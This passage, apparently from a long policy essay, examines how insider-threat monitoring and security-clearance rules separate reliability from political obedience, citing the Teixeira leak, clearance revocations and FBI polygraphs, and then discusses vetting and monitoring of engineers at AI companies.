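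An employer can therefore detect a planned refusal much more easily if staff organise it at work. To monitor planning outside work, the employer would need powers or informants that the insider-threat rules do not provide.

### The Teixeira leak

In April 2023 the FBI arrested Jack Teixeira, a 21-year-old airman first class in the Massachusetts Air National Guard. He had posted classified documents, many about the war in Ukraine, on Discord, a chat platform popular with video gamers. His job maintaining computers for the 102nd Intelligence Wing on Cape Cod gave him access to the Joint Worldwide Intelligence Communications System, the Pentagon's top-secret network. He pleaded guilty, and in November 2024 a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison.

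His case is a good test of the system because the minimum standards were ten years old and covered the kind of network he took the documents from.

Prosecutors used computer logs to show that he had run hundreds of searches unrelated to his job. In July 2022 he searched the classified network for information about several mass shootings, and on April 6, 2023, as news of the documents spread, he searched it for the word "leak". The logs were useful as evidence afterward, but no public account describes an alert that led anyone to stop him beforehand.

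Printing was an even weaker point. The minimum standards list print logs among the data an insider-threat program should be able to get, but the Air Force's inspector general found that Teixeira's unit had no controls to monitor print jobs, and that members of a small night shift could print large numbers of documents unsupervised. He carried the printouts home, photographed them and posted the pictures from his own devices, and no software on his work computer could have detected those steps.

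In September 2022 a member of Jack Teixeira's unit saw him taking notes on classified intelligence, and his superiors told him to stop. In October they told him to stop his "deep dives" into intelligence. In late January 2023 another member saw him looking at intelligence unrelated to his job. The inspector general found that some people in the unit knew of as many as four such incidents. A few who knew the most deliberately kept the full details from security officials because they feared the officials would overreact. The inspector general concluded that a proper report from any of them could have shortened the leak by months.

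The inspector general also blamed a "lack of supervision" and found that staff had confused access to a system with the need to know what was on it, according to Nextgov's *USAF cracks down on ‘need to know’ violations in wake of Discord leaks* (2023). The unit made this confusion worse by inviting its computer staff to weekly intelligence briefings to show them why their work mattered. In that setting, an airman who read intelligence reports may have seemed interested in his work rather than dangerous.

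The leak was partly a failure of the software, as well as of Teixeira's colleagues. An analysis system that compared his searches with those of other computer maintainers should have had a good chance of picking him out, provided someone had set it up to do so and had time to look at the result. Still, his supervisors noticed the problem without software and chose to deal with it quietly, much as the Navy had with Alexis.

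The government had already paid to record Teixeira's searches, but it did not review the records promptly. Such review requires reading large volumes of text, which AI can do cheaply.

### What changed afterwards

The Air Force disciplined 15 people, from sergeants to colonels, for dereliction of duty. It removed the wing's commander, Colonel Sean Riley, and gave the work of Teixeira's intelligence group to other units, according to MPR News' *The Air National Guard disciplines 15 members in wake of Discord* (2023). It also tightened its need-to-know rules.

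In mid-2023, the Pentagon announced a new office to oversee user activity monitoring and improve threat detection across its networks. In December 2024, it issued an instruction replacing the directive that had governed military insider-threat programs since 2014. The instruction requires the chief of the National Guard Bureau to write procedures for applying the policy to Guard members. Every insider-threat hub must cover everyone assigned to its organisation and promptly pass on signs of a threat to the hub of the person's home unit. Commanders and managers must have procedures for reporting worrying behaviour to the hub, and components must hold people accountable for following them.

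The instruction also defines an insider threat broadly, to include anyone who once had access to the department's information, facilities or people. The harm can be the loss or degradation of government "or company" resources and capabilities, or physical harm to that person, but the definition requires an act that breaks a law or policy.

The founding documents appear not to have changed. In May 2026 DCSA still based contractors' duties on the 2011 order and the 2012 standards, and the National Insider Threat Task Force cites both on the web page that lists its 2026 training for hub staff.

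The newest federal guidance is the voluntary *Insider Threat Mitigation Guide*, which the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) revised on September 9, 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide* reports that the revision adds advice on remote work, artificial intelligence and employees who leave on bad terms. Any organisation can use the guide, including companies whose staff have no security clearances.

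## Trustworthiness, loyalty and dissent

If an analyst at an insider-threat hub reads the engineer's message about refusing to build the new system, what officials may lawfully do depends on which of the engineer's qualities they are judging.

They might judge whether the engineer will keep classified information from people who shouldn't have it. They might judge the engineer's allegiance to the United States, which would be in doubt if the engineer worked for a foreign power or wanted to overthrow the government. Or they might judge the engineer's obedience to a particular leader or project. The engineer's message is almost entirely evidence about obedience.

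Security clearance rules cover reliability and allegiance but not obedience. Parts of the rules are vague, though, and outsiders have little power to check how officials apply them.

### What the guidelines cover

Security Executive Agent Directive 4 (SEAD 4), *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), contains the 13 guidelines that adjudicators use. The director of national intelligence, who is the Security Executive Agent, issued it. Adjudicators must consider everything that bears on a person's "loyalty and allegiance to the United States", honesty, judgment, reliability and ability to protect classified information. The standard does not mention loyalty to a president, an agency head or an employer.

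Guideline A, on allegiance, is narrower than its title suggests. Its drafters accepted that there is "no positive test for allegiance" and listed warning signs instead. These include supporting sabotage, espionage, treason, terrorism or sedition, and sympathising with people who commit them. Another is sympathy with groups that use force or other illegal means to overthrow or influence the government, or to stop officials from doing their jobs. Henderson (2019), a commentator on clearance decisions, says the guideline concerns unlawful speech and action, and notes that most of what people think of as allegiance falls under the separate guidelines on foreign influence and foreign preference.

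A contractor's employee commits no crime by declining to write software, but a federal employee commits one by striking. An adjudicator could therefore argue that a federal employee who urged colleagues to strike was supporting illegal means of influencing the government. That reading would stretch a guideline written with saboteurs and terrorists in mind, but the wording does not exclude it.

The guidelines neither treat lawful criticism of the government as a security concern nor protect it. SEAD 4 prohibits discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex, national origin, disability or sexual orientation, but does not list political opinion.

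Guideline E, on personal conduct, gives an adjudicator more discretion. Its concerns include "unwillingness to comply with rules and regulations", "disruptive" behaviour and significant misuse of an employer's time or resources. Problems too minor to disqualify someone individually can do so together if they suggest questionable judgment. The engineer hid an arrest, has a bad performance review and used a work computer to urge colleagues to refuse work. An adjudicator who wanted to revoke the clearance could base a plausible decision on those facts without mentioning the engineer's opinion of the project. Adjudicators must also resolve any doubt in favour of national security.

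Under the same guideline, someone who refuses to answer an investigator's lawful questions or take a required polygraph test will normally lose their clearance. Lying to an investigator about having criticised an agency's director could also be a security concern, even though the criticism itself is not.

A fair adjudicator would have good grounds to disregard the message. SEAD 4 requires adjudicators to weigh the whole person, including the employee's motives, how serious the conduct was and whether it is likely to recur. They can also close a case with a warning. The outcome therefore depends a lot on the adjudicator's good faith.

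### What courts will review

If the engineer lost the clearance, a court would probably refuse to consider whether the decision was right, because of the case of Thomas Egan, a labourer at a Navy submarine facility in Bremerton, Washington. Egan lost his job after the Navy denied him a clearance because of his criminal record. He appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals against dismissal.

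The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) that the Merit Systems Protection Board could check whether the Navy had denied the clearance, whether the job required one and whether the Navy had followed its procedures, but could not review the merits of the denial. The court reasoned that a clearance decision is a prediction about whether someone might compromise sensitive information, and that an outside body without expertise cannot reasonably review it.

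That argument is about whether people can be trusted with secrets, and the case depended on what Congress had meant in a statute. But officials and scholars often cite the case to support broad and even unchecked presidential powers, according to *Judicial Interpretations of Egan* (Fisher, 2009), a study for the Law Library of Congress. In 2024 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, extended Egan's reasoning to constitutional claims. It held in *Lee v. Garland* that judges cannot hear even a free-speech claim if it challenges the reasons for revoking a particular person's clearance.

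The D.C. Circuit does review the methods agencies use. In 1993 it considered whether certain questions in the clearance process violated employees' privacy and their right not to incriminate themselves. In 2012 it held that courts could hear a discrimination claim from an FBI employee if a colleague had knowingly given the security office false information about him.

A court could consider whether a program that searched everyone's messages for criticism of a leader was constitutional, because the program would be a method of gathering information. But if an agency used one of those messages to revoke an engineer's clearance, and presented the decision as a judgment about reliability, courts might not review the decision.

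### Whistleblowers

People who report wrongdoing have more protection than people who merely disagree. Presidential Policy Directive 19 (PPD-19), which President Obama issued in 2012, bars agencies from retaliating against someone for a "protected disclosure" by taking any action that affects their access to classified information. A person who suspects reprisal can complain to their agency's inspector general, an internal watchdog, according to the government's guide *Whistleblower Protections for Employees With Security Clearances*.

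Congress wrote similar protection into section 3341 of title 50 of the U.S. Code in 2014. The section calls for procedures that let people appeal and, "to the extent practicable", keep their government employment status in the meantime.

To be protected, a disclosure must concern a matter such as lawbreaking, gross waste, abuse of authority or a serious danger to public safety, and it must go to an approved recipient. An engineer who reports that a system would illegally spy on Americans should qualify, but one who thinks a lawful system is immoral usually would not. Remedies come mainly from within the executive branch, because the 2014 law creates no right to sue over the merits of a clearance decision.

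It is hard to tell how well these rules work. In a review covering several years from 2018, GAO found four FBI whistleblowers who alleged retaliation through their clearances. The small number of complaints could mean that such retaliation is rare, or that people don't know about the process or don't trust it. GAO also found that the Justice Department could not clearly explain to FBI whistleblowers their newer right to appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, because the law that created this right was ambiguous.

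### Strikes, unions and joint action

Whistleblower rules protect individuals who report something. A collective refusal depends instead on labour law, which treats federal employees and contractors' employees very differently.

Federal employees may not strike. The law bars anyone who strikes against the government, or asserts a right to do so, from holding a federal job. Strikers can also go to prison for up to a year and a day. In 1981 President Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 air traffic controllers who had walked out.

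Many federal employees could bargain through a union, but the 1978 law on federal unions excluded the CIA, the FBI and the National Security Agency. It also lets a president exclude other agencies whose primary function is intelligence, investigation or national security. President Trump used this power on an unusual scale in Executive Order 14251 of March 2025, which ended bargaining rights across most of the Defense Department and at agencies with a less obvious link to security, such as the Environmental Protection Agency. A second order in August added others, including NASA.

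The White House argued that bargaining could obstruct agencies with national security duties. In its fact sheet, it also said that certain unions had "declared war on President Trump's agenda", which is a complaint about obedience. Two district judges blocked the March order for the unions that had sued, but appeals courts lifted both blocks in 2025 while the cases continued.

Contractors' employees have more freedom. The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects most private employees who act together for "mutual aid or protection", whether or not they have a union. In 1962 the Supreme Court upheld an order to reinstate seven machinists who had walked out of a bitterly cold workshop.

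The law protects staff less when they object to what their employer makes than when they object to how it treats them. In 1953 the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of television technicians who had handed out leaflets attacking the quality of their station's programmes without mentioning their contract dispute. The court considered this disloyal. The law would probably protect an engineers' letter about overwork on a weapons project, but it might not protect a letter arguing that nobody should build the weapon.

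### Five ways to object

The engineer's safest next step would be to complain to an inspector general that the new system breaks the law. Using an approved channel is evidence of reliability, and a separate law forbids most defence contractors from punishing employees who report lawbreaking connected with a contract. The complaint is disobedient only in the sense that a manager may have wanted the engineer to stay quiet.

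The engineer could instead decline the assignment. That isn't a security concern under the clearance guidelines, but the employer can usually reassign or dismiss the engineer anyway. Because a clearance depends on a sponsored job, dismissal ends access to classified information without any ruling on trustworthiness. The law protects federal employees who refuse an order that would require them to break the law, but not those who simply think the order is wrong.

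Signing a public letter with no classified content is also no evidence of whether someone can keep secrets. Federal employees who sign as private citizens have some protection under the First Amendment, because courts weigh their interest in speaking on public matters against the agency's interest in running smoothly. The First Amendment does not apply to private employers, so the engineer would have to rely on labour law. Once the letter is published, management can read the signers' names in it without any surveillance.

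If the engineer talks to a reporter, what they say matters most. Passing on classified information is a crime and a direct failure of reliability, and whistleblower rules don't protect it. Giving an unclassified opinion of the project is only dissent, but an investigation might not distinguish between the two. The Justice Department's 2025 guidelines on leak investigations cover "privileged and other sensitive information" as well as classified material, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Kash Patel targets press, leakers as FBI director* (2025).

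Courts have set some limits on such investigations. In November 2026 a federal appeals court blocked the administration from obtaining a large set of journalists' LinkedIn records in a leak case. The judges found that the "overbroad" search would expose countless confidential sources unrelated to the case, according to Political Wire's *Appeals Court Hands Trump Setback in Leak Probe* (2026).

Drafting a joint letter on a monitored system is probably the riskiest of the lawful choices. Even if the draft matches the public letter, the employer could read it when only three people have agreed to sign. The engineer has consented to monitoring, and the labor board ruled in 2019 that private employers may generally stop staff from using work email to organise. An adjudicator could treat the drafting as misuse of the employer's resources. Writing the same letter at home would give the engineer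 a good deal of protection.

### Revoked clearances and dismissed officers

Since early 2025 the federal government has used several security tools against people for reasons that appear political. The clearance revocations are the best documented because officials announced them and judges examined them.

On March 22, 2025, President Trump ordered every agency to revoke the clearances of a list of named people. The list included Joe Biden, Kamala Harris, Hillary Clinton and former Secretary of State Antony Blinken, according to the ACLU of D.C.'s *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* (2026). It also included Mark Zaid, a lawyer who had held a clearance for more than two decades. In 2019 he had represented the intelligence whistleblower whose complaint led to Trump's first impeachment, and in February 2025 he had sued the government on behalf of FBI employees.

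Zaid sued again, this time on his own behalf. The director of national intelligence had announced that the people losing their clearances had "abused public trust for political purposes". The government argued that judges could not review the decision, and that its aim might have been the legitimate one of protecting classified information. In *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* (2025), Judge Amir Ali of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia rejected both arguments. No agency had assessed whether Zaid could keep secrets, and the president's memorandum referred to the "national interest" without mentioning national security. Ali found, on the evidence so far, that Zaid's work for clients opposed to the government was the "sole reason" for the revocation, and he ordered the government not to apply the memorandum to Zaid.

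Four other judges in the same court had already struck down orders that penalized law firms, in part by threatening their lawyers' clearances. One of them told the government to reverse any suspensions or revocations it had made under the order against Jenner & Block.

The government appealed all five rulings. At a hearing on May 14, 2026, its lawyer argued that courts have no power to review a president's decision to revoke a clearance, whatever the reason, including race or religion (Foretek, *DOJ Asserts Broad Power In BigLaw Executive Order Appeal*, 2026). The three judges questioned both sides about national security and the limits of presidential power, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Law Firm Targeting Over Security Queried by Judges* (2026). The appeals appear to be still pending in early December 2026.

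These rulings would help the engineer less than they helped Zaid, who won because the government had skipped the usual individual assessment. If an agency assessed the engineer individually and wrote that the engineer had shown poor judgment, it could rely on *Egan* and *Lee*. The government kept a similar option open in Zaid's case. It said that it would obey the order during the appeal, but that agencies might try to revoke his clearance again for new reasons, according to Law360's *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President et al*. The order protects only Zaid, not the 14 other people named in the memorandum.

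The CIA and ODNI also dismissed intelligence officers who had worked on diversity and accessibility assignments. Their agencies had given them this work, and it counted against them once the leadership changed. In July 2026 a divided federal appeals court upheld an order requiring the agencies to let these officers appeal, according to Law360's *4th Circ. Says Fired CIA Officers Must Be Allowed To Appeal*. The government then asked the full court to review the decision.

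### A wider power to dismiss

On June 30, 2026, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets personnel policy for the civil service, published a rule on "suitability", the test of character and conduct for federal employment. The rule amends title 5, part 731 of the federal regulations and took effect on July 30. Before then, OPM could act against serving employees only if they had lied or committed fraud to get their jobs. It can now remove them for conduct after they were hired and bar them from jobs across the government, according to OPM's *Implementation Guide* (2026).

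OPM holds this power itself, although FedManager's *New OPM Rule Makes It Easier to Remove Federal Employees* describes the rule as giving it to agencies. Agencies develop cases and refer them to OPM. Continuous vetting alerts are one expected source of cases, but an agency must confirm an alert and investigate before referring a case. Clearance decisions follow a separate process.

OPM (2025) justified the change by arguing that agencies vetted people rigorously at hiring but had few tools for dealing with egregious conduct afterwards. As written, the rule is about misconduct. OPM's guide lists fraud, illegal drug use and dishonesty as grounds for removal, but not political opinion, and an agency must tie its evidence to a listed factor.

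The rule could still affect dissenters indirectly. Executive Order 14210, which led to it, asked OPM to add grounds such as misusing government equipment and breaking nondisclosure obligations. An official hostile to a group of employees might try to treat a petition drafted on office computers as misuse of equipment.

OPM has also changed the appeals process. It proposed that employees it had decided to remove would appeal to OPM itself. A final rule on appeals took effect on September 2, 2026, and OPM (2026) expects it to make the process more efficient and rigorous. No public evidence shows that OPM has used its new power against political critics, and no court appears to have ruled on that power yet.

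### Polygraphs and message scanning

The evidence on polygraphs comes mostly from anonymous officials. In April 2025 Kash Patel, the FBI director, ordered polygraph tests to find who was leaking to the press. A spokesperson justified them by citing "potential damage to security protocols at the bureau". That reason fits the normal purpose of vetting, because such leaks bear on whether an employee is reliable.

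In July the New York Times reported that some questions went further. Its sources said the FBI had asked senior employees whether they had said anything negative about Patel, and had used the tests to try to find out who told reporters that Patel had asked for a service weapon. Marcus's *The FBI is using lie detectors to test employee loyalty* includes the account of Michael Feinberg, a former senior agent, who said the bureau threatened him with a polygraph over his friendship with a dismissed critic of Trump. Feinberg resigned without taking it.

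Dozens of people took the polygraph tests, but it is unclear how many had to answer questions about Patel, according to the Times report quoted in Raw Story's *'Weak': Kash Patel slammed as he polygraphs FBI officials for bad-mouthing him*. The FBI declined to comment on what it called personnel matters. Patel later told a Senate committee that he was unaware of reports of such questions, without denying that examiners had asked them. A writer for Lawfare, a website on national security law, did not believe that he was unaware.

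Defense One (2025) reported that Patel had also granted polygraph waivers to his deputy, Dan Bongino, and two other staff. Former officials could not recall another senior official who had received a waiver and then a Top Secret clearance. If the accounts are accurate, the bureau relaxed a check on reliability for the director's allies while using the polygraph to question other staff about their opinion of him.

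The report that comes closest to describing automated loyalty surveillance is also the least certain. It is an April 2025 Reuters investigation, which the Utah broadcaster KSL carried as *Musk's DOGE using AI to snoop on federal workers, sources say*. Two sources said Trump appointees had told EPA managers that the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting team led by Elon Musk, was using AI to monitor staff. The software, they said, would cover Microsoft Teams, a workplace chat and calling program, and look for language hostile to Trump or Musk. A third source gave a similar account. One manager reportedly warned staff, "Be careful what you say, what you type and what you do."

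Reuters could not confirm that anyone had put such a system into use. The White House, DOGE and Musk did not respond. The EPA said it was looking at AI to improve "administrative efficiencies" and was not using it to make personnel decisions with DOGE, but did not directly address whether it was monitoring staff. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) requested records from the EPA, the Department of Veterans Affairs and DOGE to find out who was carrying out any surveillance and what software they were using.

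If the sources were right, the system had nothing to do with protecting secrets. The EPA's ordinary chats are unclassified, and most of its employees enforce environmental law. Searching those chats for hostility to two men would test only obedience. Even if nobody switched the software on, managers had already heard that it was scanning their staff's messages.

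## Vetting and monitoring of engineers at AI companies

If the engineer leaves the defence contractor for an AI company in San Francisco, he or she loses access to classified information, and most of the rules described so far stop applying. Few of the engineer's new colleagues hold a clearance, although foreign governments have strong reasons to steal what the company builds.

The most valuable target is usually a model's weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Companies also guard their research methods, plans and unreleased models.

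### A contract in place of a clearance

The company's authority over the engineer comes from an employment contract. Most American employees work "at will", meaning either side can end the job at any time for any legal reason. The engineer normally also signs a nondisclosure agreement and accepts a policy that lets the company monitor its own devices and accounts. With that consent, the company can generally read work email and chat and log who opens which files. It could also record keystrokes, as agencies must be able to do on classified computers.

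This gives a company more freedom than the government in some ways. Unlike a government adjudicator, a company can cut off an engineer's access to a model, or dismiss the engineer, without following a published standard or offering an appeal. To challenge the decision, the engineer would have to show that it broke the contract or a law, such as the one protecting employees who complain together about working conditions.

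But the company also knows less about its staff. It cannot search the terrorism, border and suspicious-transaction records used in continuous vetting, and the FBI does not normally notify it of arrests. It relies on commercial background checks, public records and what applicants disclose. It also has less power over its staff. California does not enforce most noncompete agreements, so an engineer who loses a job can often start at a rival within days, whereas losing a clearance can shut someone out of a whole field.

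### The government's offer of help

The government has offered to provide some of the security that AI companies lack. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated June 5, directed the defence and energy departments, the director of national intelligence and the director of the National Security Agency to form partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to secure the most advanced AI. The partnerships could include sharing threat intelligence, staging mock attacks, protecting data centres and "assisting with personnel vetting".

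The memorandum does not specify which employees the government would vet, which records it would search or what would happen after a bad result. The law firm Crowell & Moring points out in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) that companies can decline. An employee whose company accepts may be able to refuse only by leaving.

The memorandum also requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system on which the military depends. Engineers who objected to a military use would therefore have to refuse before delivery, because their employer could not switch the system off afterwards. The memorandum forbids national security agencies to use AI to "censor free speech" or for unlawful surveillance, but that ban does not cover a company's monitoring of its own staff. It also gives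 nobody a right to sue.

The agencies had 120 days, until October 3, to develop the partnerships. On September 29 the White House announced an executive order on "super intelligence" and an accord with the industry. The vice president praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026). A few days later President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). Clayton's office also sets the rules for security clearances, so the new body could easily take up vetting. By early December, though, the government did not appear to have announced any vetting partnership. It could have started one quietly, since the memorandum does not require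 agencies to publish their arrangements.

Export controls give the government a more forceful tool. Under them, showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. On June 12, a week after the memorandum, the Commerce Department told the AI developer Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its models Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not screen users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide and cut off its own foreign employees' access. The department lifted the controls on June 30, according to *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, an article in the online national security law journal *Just Security*.

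If the government extended the ordinary clearance system, which requires citizenship, to AI companies, it would shut out many of the people who build the models. In July 2023, about 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated, according to a count by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology that Just Security cites. Some of them are US citizens, but many are not.

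### Vetting by level of access

Just Security proposes keeping those people by vetting each employee in proportion to the harm their access could do. Most staff would only have their immigration status checked and their names searched for on government lists.

Employees who query unreleased models, or who test whether models can help with cyberattacks or with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, would face a review of their "substantive contacts". Arms-export rules already use this test, which covers regular travel to certain countries, continuing contact with those countries' agents or citizens, business and financial ties, and other conduct that suggests someone might pass technology on.

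The strictest vetting would apply to the few people who could move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards. For them, companies would adapt the government's 13 guidelines and use a long questionnaire and continuous vetting. The article lists foreign influence, foreign preference and financial vulnerability as factors to weigh, and does not mention an employee's opinion of the company or its projects.

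Companies would also log everything that staff type into internal models and that the models produce. Other industries need only record who opened a file. An AI model can generate controlled information on request, so a record of who used it would not show what that person learned. This is a sound reason to log the full exchange, but the log would hold much more than questions about weapons. If an engineer asked an internal model to improve a letter objecting to a project, the company would have the draft, the author's name and the time.

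In a second, more detailed proposal, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) set out what a company would need to resist the world's most capable spy agencies. "SL5" stands for Security Level 5, the top grade in a scale that RAND published in 2024. Their group, the SL5 Task Force, is a non-profit that wants companies to be able to reach this level by 2028 or 2029. Security chiefs at Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the March 2026 draft but, according to the acknowledgements, contributors do not necessarily endorse it.

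The draft gives every job one of five Sensitivity Levels, and each level adds to the obligations of the one below.

| Level | Vetting | Monitoring | Added obligations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary company access) | Disclosure form and baseline checks; repeated every 18 months | Periodic criminal checks and account audits | Nondisclosure agreement; acceptance of monitoring |
| 2 | Disclosure form and checks | As for level 1 | As for level 1 |
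| 3 | Deeper checks | More intensive than level 2 | Reporting foreign contacts; limits on second jobs |
| 4 | Adds interviews with the employee and referees | More intensive than level 3 | Notice of travel; acceptance of two-person approval |
| 5 (custodians of model weights) | As for level 4, repeated every 13 months | Intensive monitoring of what they do on restricted systems | Special rules for custodians; restrictions after leaving |

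The disclosure form, which the draft calls a "Private SF-86", is modeled on the government's clearance questionnaire but relies on sources that a company can lawfully use. Checks are much more frequent than the old periodic reinvestigations, partly because a company cannot see the government's databases between checks.

Only people at level 5 could enter the most protected areas without an escort, and two of them would have to be present at all times. At least one level 5 custodian would have to take part in approving any operation on the weights. These rules are meant to stop a lone thief, but they would also make it hard to carry out an operation if the few custodians all refused to approve it.

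Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting is good enough against a foreign state, and list the question as unresolved. A June 2026 revision, the SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening*, offers two options. Government investigators and adjudicators could vet the staff, which would give the strongest assurance but might need a new law. Or companies could run the five levels themselves, ideally with some information from the government.

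### California's law on background reports

Most leading AI companies have their headquarters in California, where the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act limits secret vetting. An employer that hires an outside firm to investigate someone's background must first tell the person in writing what the investigation will cover and get their written permission. The person can also request a copy of the report.

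In ordinary hiring, showing candidates their background reports protects them from losing work over errors they would otherwise never see, but a report on suspected foreign ties could warn a spy and reveal how investigators found those ties. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, an organisation that works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that the law can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence. He said such an assessment "is not something that should be shared with the employment candidate."

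Just Security suggests that the government could do the sensitive checks, keep the findings and give the company only a recommendation about access. Congress could also override the state's procedures for a defined set of sensitive AI jobs. Either change would help catch spies, but the first could leave an innocent engineer worse off than a clearance holder. The company might withdraw access based on a recommendation that the engineer could not read, and the engineer could not use the clearance appeal process without a clearance.

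The state law also offers limited protection against loyalty surveillance. It governs reports that an employer buys from outside investigators, so it does not cover a company that searches its own chat logs for complaints.

### The recorder in the conference room

On September 30, 2026, staff at OpenAI found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Someone had hidden it in toilet paper about two days earlier, and its contents were encrypted, according to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). Executives used the room for confidential discussions of research and strategy and for briefings with government officials.

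Prosecutors charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer who had joined OpenAI in July 2025, with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations. They allege that cameras showed him near the room on several dates, although he had no authority to enter it, and that a hidden camera later filmed him checking the device. On October 5, security staff opened a bag left in another room and found his wallet and a second, similar recorder, according to the complaint as described in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026), an article on a website about AI incidents.

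He was arrested on October 9, and OpenAI dismissed him. He did not enter a plea at his first hearing, and the allegations remain unproven. Officials spoke of foreign threats, but the charge concerns interception, not work for a foreign government. OpenAI said it had no sign that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

In a statement quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI employee accused of planting a bug* (2026), the company confirmed that its own AI had helped it identify a specific employee as a suspect. It had used its models "to understand the device and where it had come from". The quoted statement leaves open which records the models searched and how much of the work people did. Prosecutors also cite questions that Alfozan allegedly put to a productivity tool about the company's buildings, meeting rooms and calendars, and chatbot prompts about building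 a recorder, so someone had evidently kept these queries.

As in Teixeira's case, stored records were useful after the event. According to the published accounts, staff found the recorder, not software. But a company that can link a hidden device to one employee could try to identify the author of an anonymous memo in the same way. The memo might be harder to trace because there would be no camera footage, but its author may have discussed it or drafted it on the company's systems.

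OpenAI has also dismissed three safety researchers over the alleged mishandling of sensitive information, according to a 2026 Wall Street Journal report cited in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns* (2026). Dismissing them for leaking technical secrets would be ordinary security enforcement, but if they passed on evidence of danger, the company was also punishing them for giving a warning.

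### The case for watching staff

AI companies have serious reasons to worry about insiders. Thiergart and colleagues designed their standard to resist an operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. An attacker with those resources could steal a model's weights by bribing or threatening an employee who already has access, instead of breaking through the company's network defences. Nobody could then recall every copy of the stolen weights.

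The stakes of vetting engineers are rising because the strongest models are unreleased. Mills (2026) reports in the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that a mathematician at Anthropic used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Unreleased models also caused some of the industry's worst safety incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. A thief could run a stolen model without the company's restrictions. Anthropic told Axios that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow for more security.

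After the arrest at OpenAI, researchers called for tighter controls on what employees can access, as DiMolfetta and Croxton reported in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem* (2026). In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo had already proposed a national program to protect AI systems, with personnel security as one of its five parts.

Many of the strongest protections do not involve reading employees' messages. Under the SL5 draft, the weights would sit on a network with no outside connection, and hardware would limit how fast data could leave it, so that a thief could not get the weights out even if other defences failed. A company can enforce that limit and the two-person rule without knowing its custodians' opinions of its leadership.

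These controls don't stop two colleagues from conspiring or an employee from leaving with a valuable research idea in their head. That is a fair argument for monitoring how staff use sensitive systems, and perhaps for looking more closely at someone with hidden foreign ties, but a weaker one for monitoring complaints. But the draft builds on a government standard whose notes cite evidence that some insider crimes follow "ongoing patterns of disgruntled behavior" and conflicts with colleagues. According to the same notes, using personnel records to look for such patterns could raise significant privacy concerns.

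### Resignations and warnings in autumn 2026

In the autumn of 2026, a search for disgruntled staff at the leading AI companies would have found many, including people who worked on safety.

On September 8, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in a public post. He had spent three years working on the early training of models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and he wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (Hopkins, *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk*, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making models behave as intended), replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, 2026).

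David Robinson left OpenAI in early October after three and a half years. He had written the safety reports for 12 product launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay for The Atlantic, he called the company's culture "broken". He argued that releasing products and then fixing what went wrong "guarantees periodic failures", and that those failures were growing as the systems became more capable. OpenAI replied that it was continuing to improve its safety measures. His departure followed the reports about the three dismissed researchers, but according to Bot Mutiny, the news site TechCrunch had reported no connection.

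In November Mills reported much wider unease, citing more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. Many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees also feared that executives would put profit before safety. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

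A security team could reasonably object to those conversations with Axios because they revealed that the companies held much stronger models and had trouble controlling them, which a competitor or a foreign government would like to know. A safety researcher could reasonably defend them because they alerted the public to a danger that employees thought their managers were underrating. Software that searched for contact with reporters, or for discussion of unreleased models outside approved channels, would flag the same messages either way.

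None of these accounts describes a collective refusal. Coxon and Robinson left separately, and Axios reported a debate about stopping work, not a stoppage. But dissent was common and partly public, and a senior manager at Anthropic dissented under their own name. Whatever monitoring the two companies do, it did not stop employees from learning that colleagues shared their doubts. It may have kept others quiet, but a news report based on the people who talked cannot show how many.

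## How accurately software can pick out a person of concern

Disgruntled staff are easy to find, but spies are so rare that even very good software will mostly flag innocent people when searching for them. This difference is due to the base rate, the share of a population that has the trait the software is meant to detect.

### The base-rate problem

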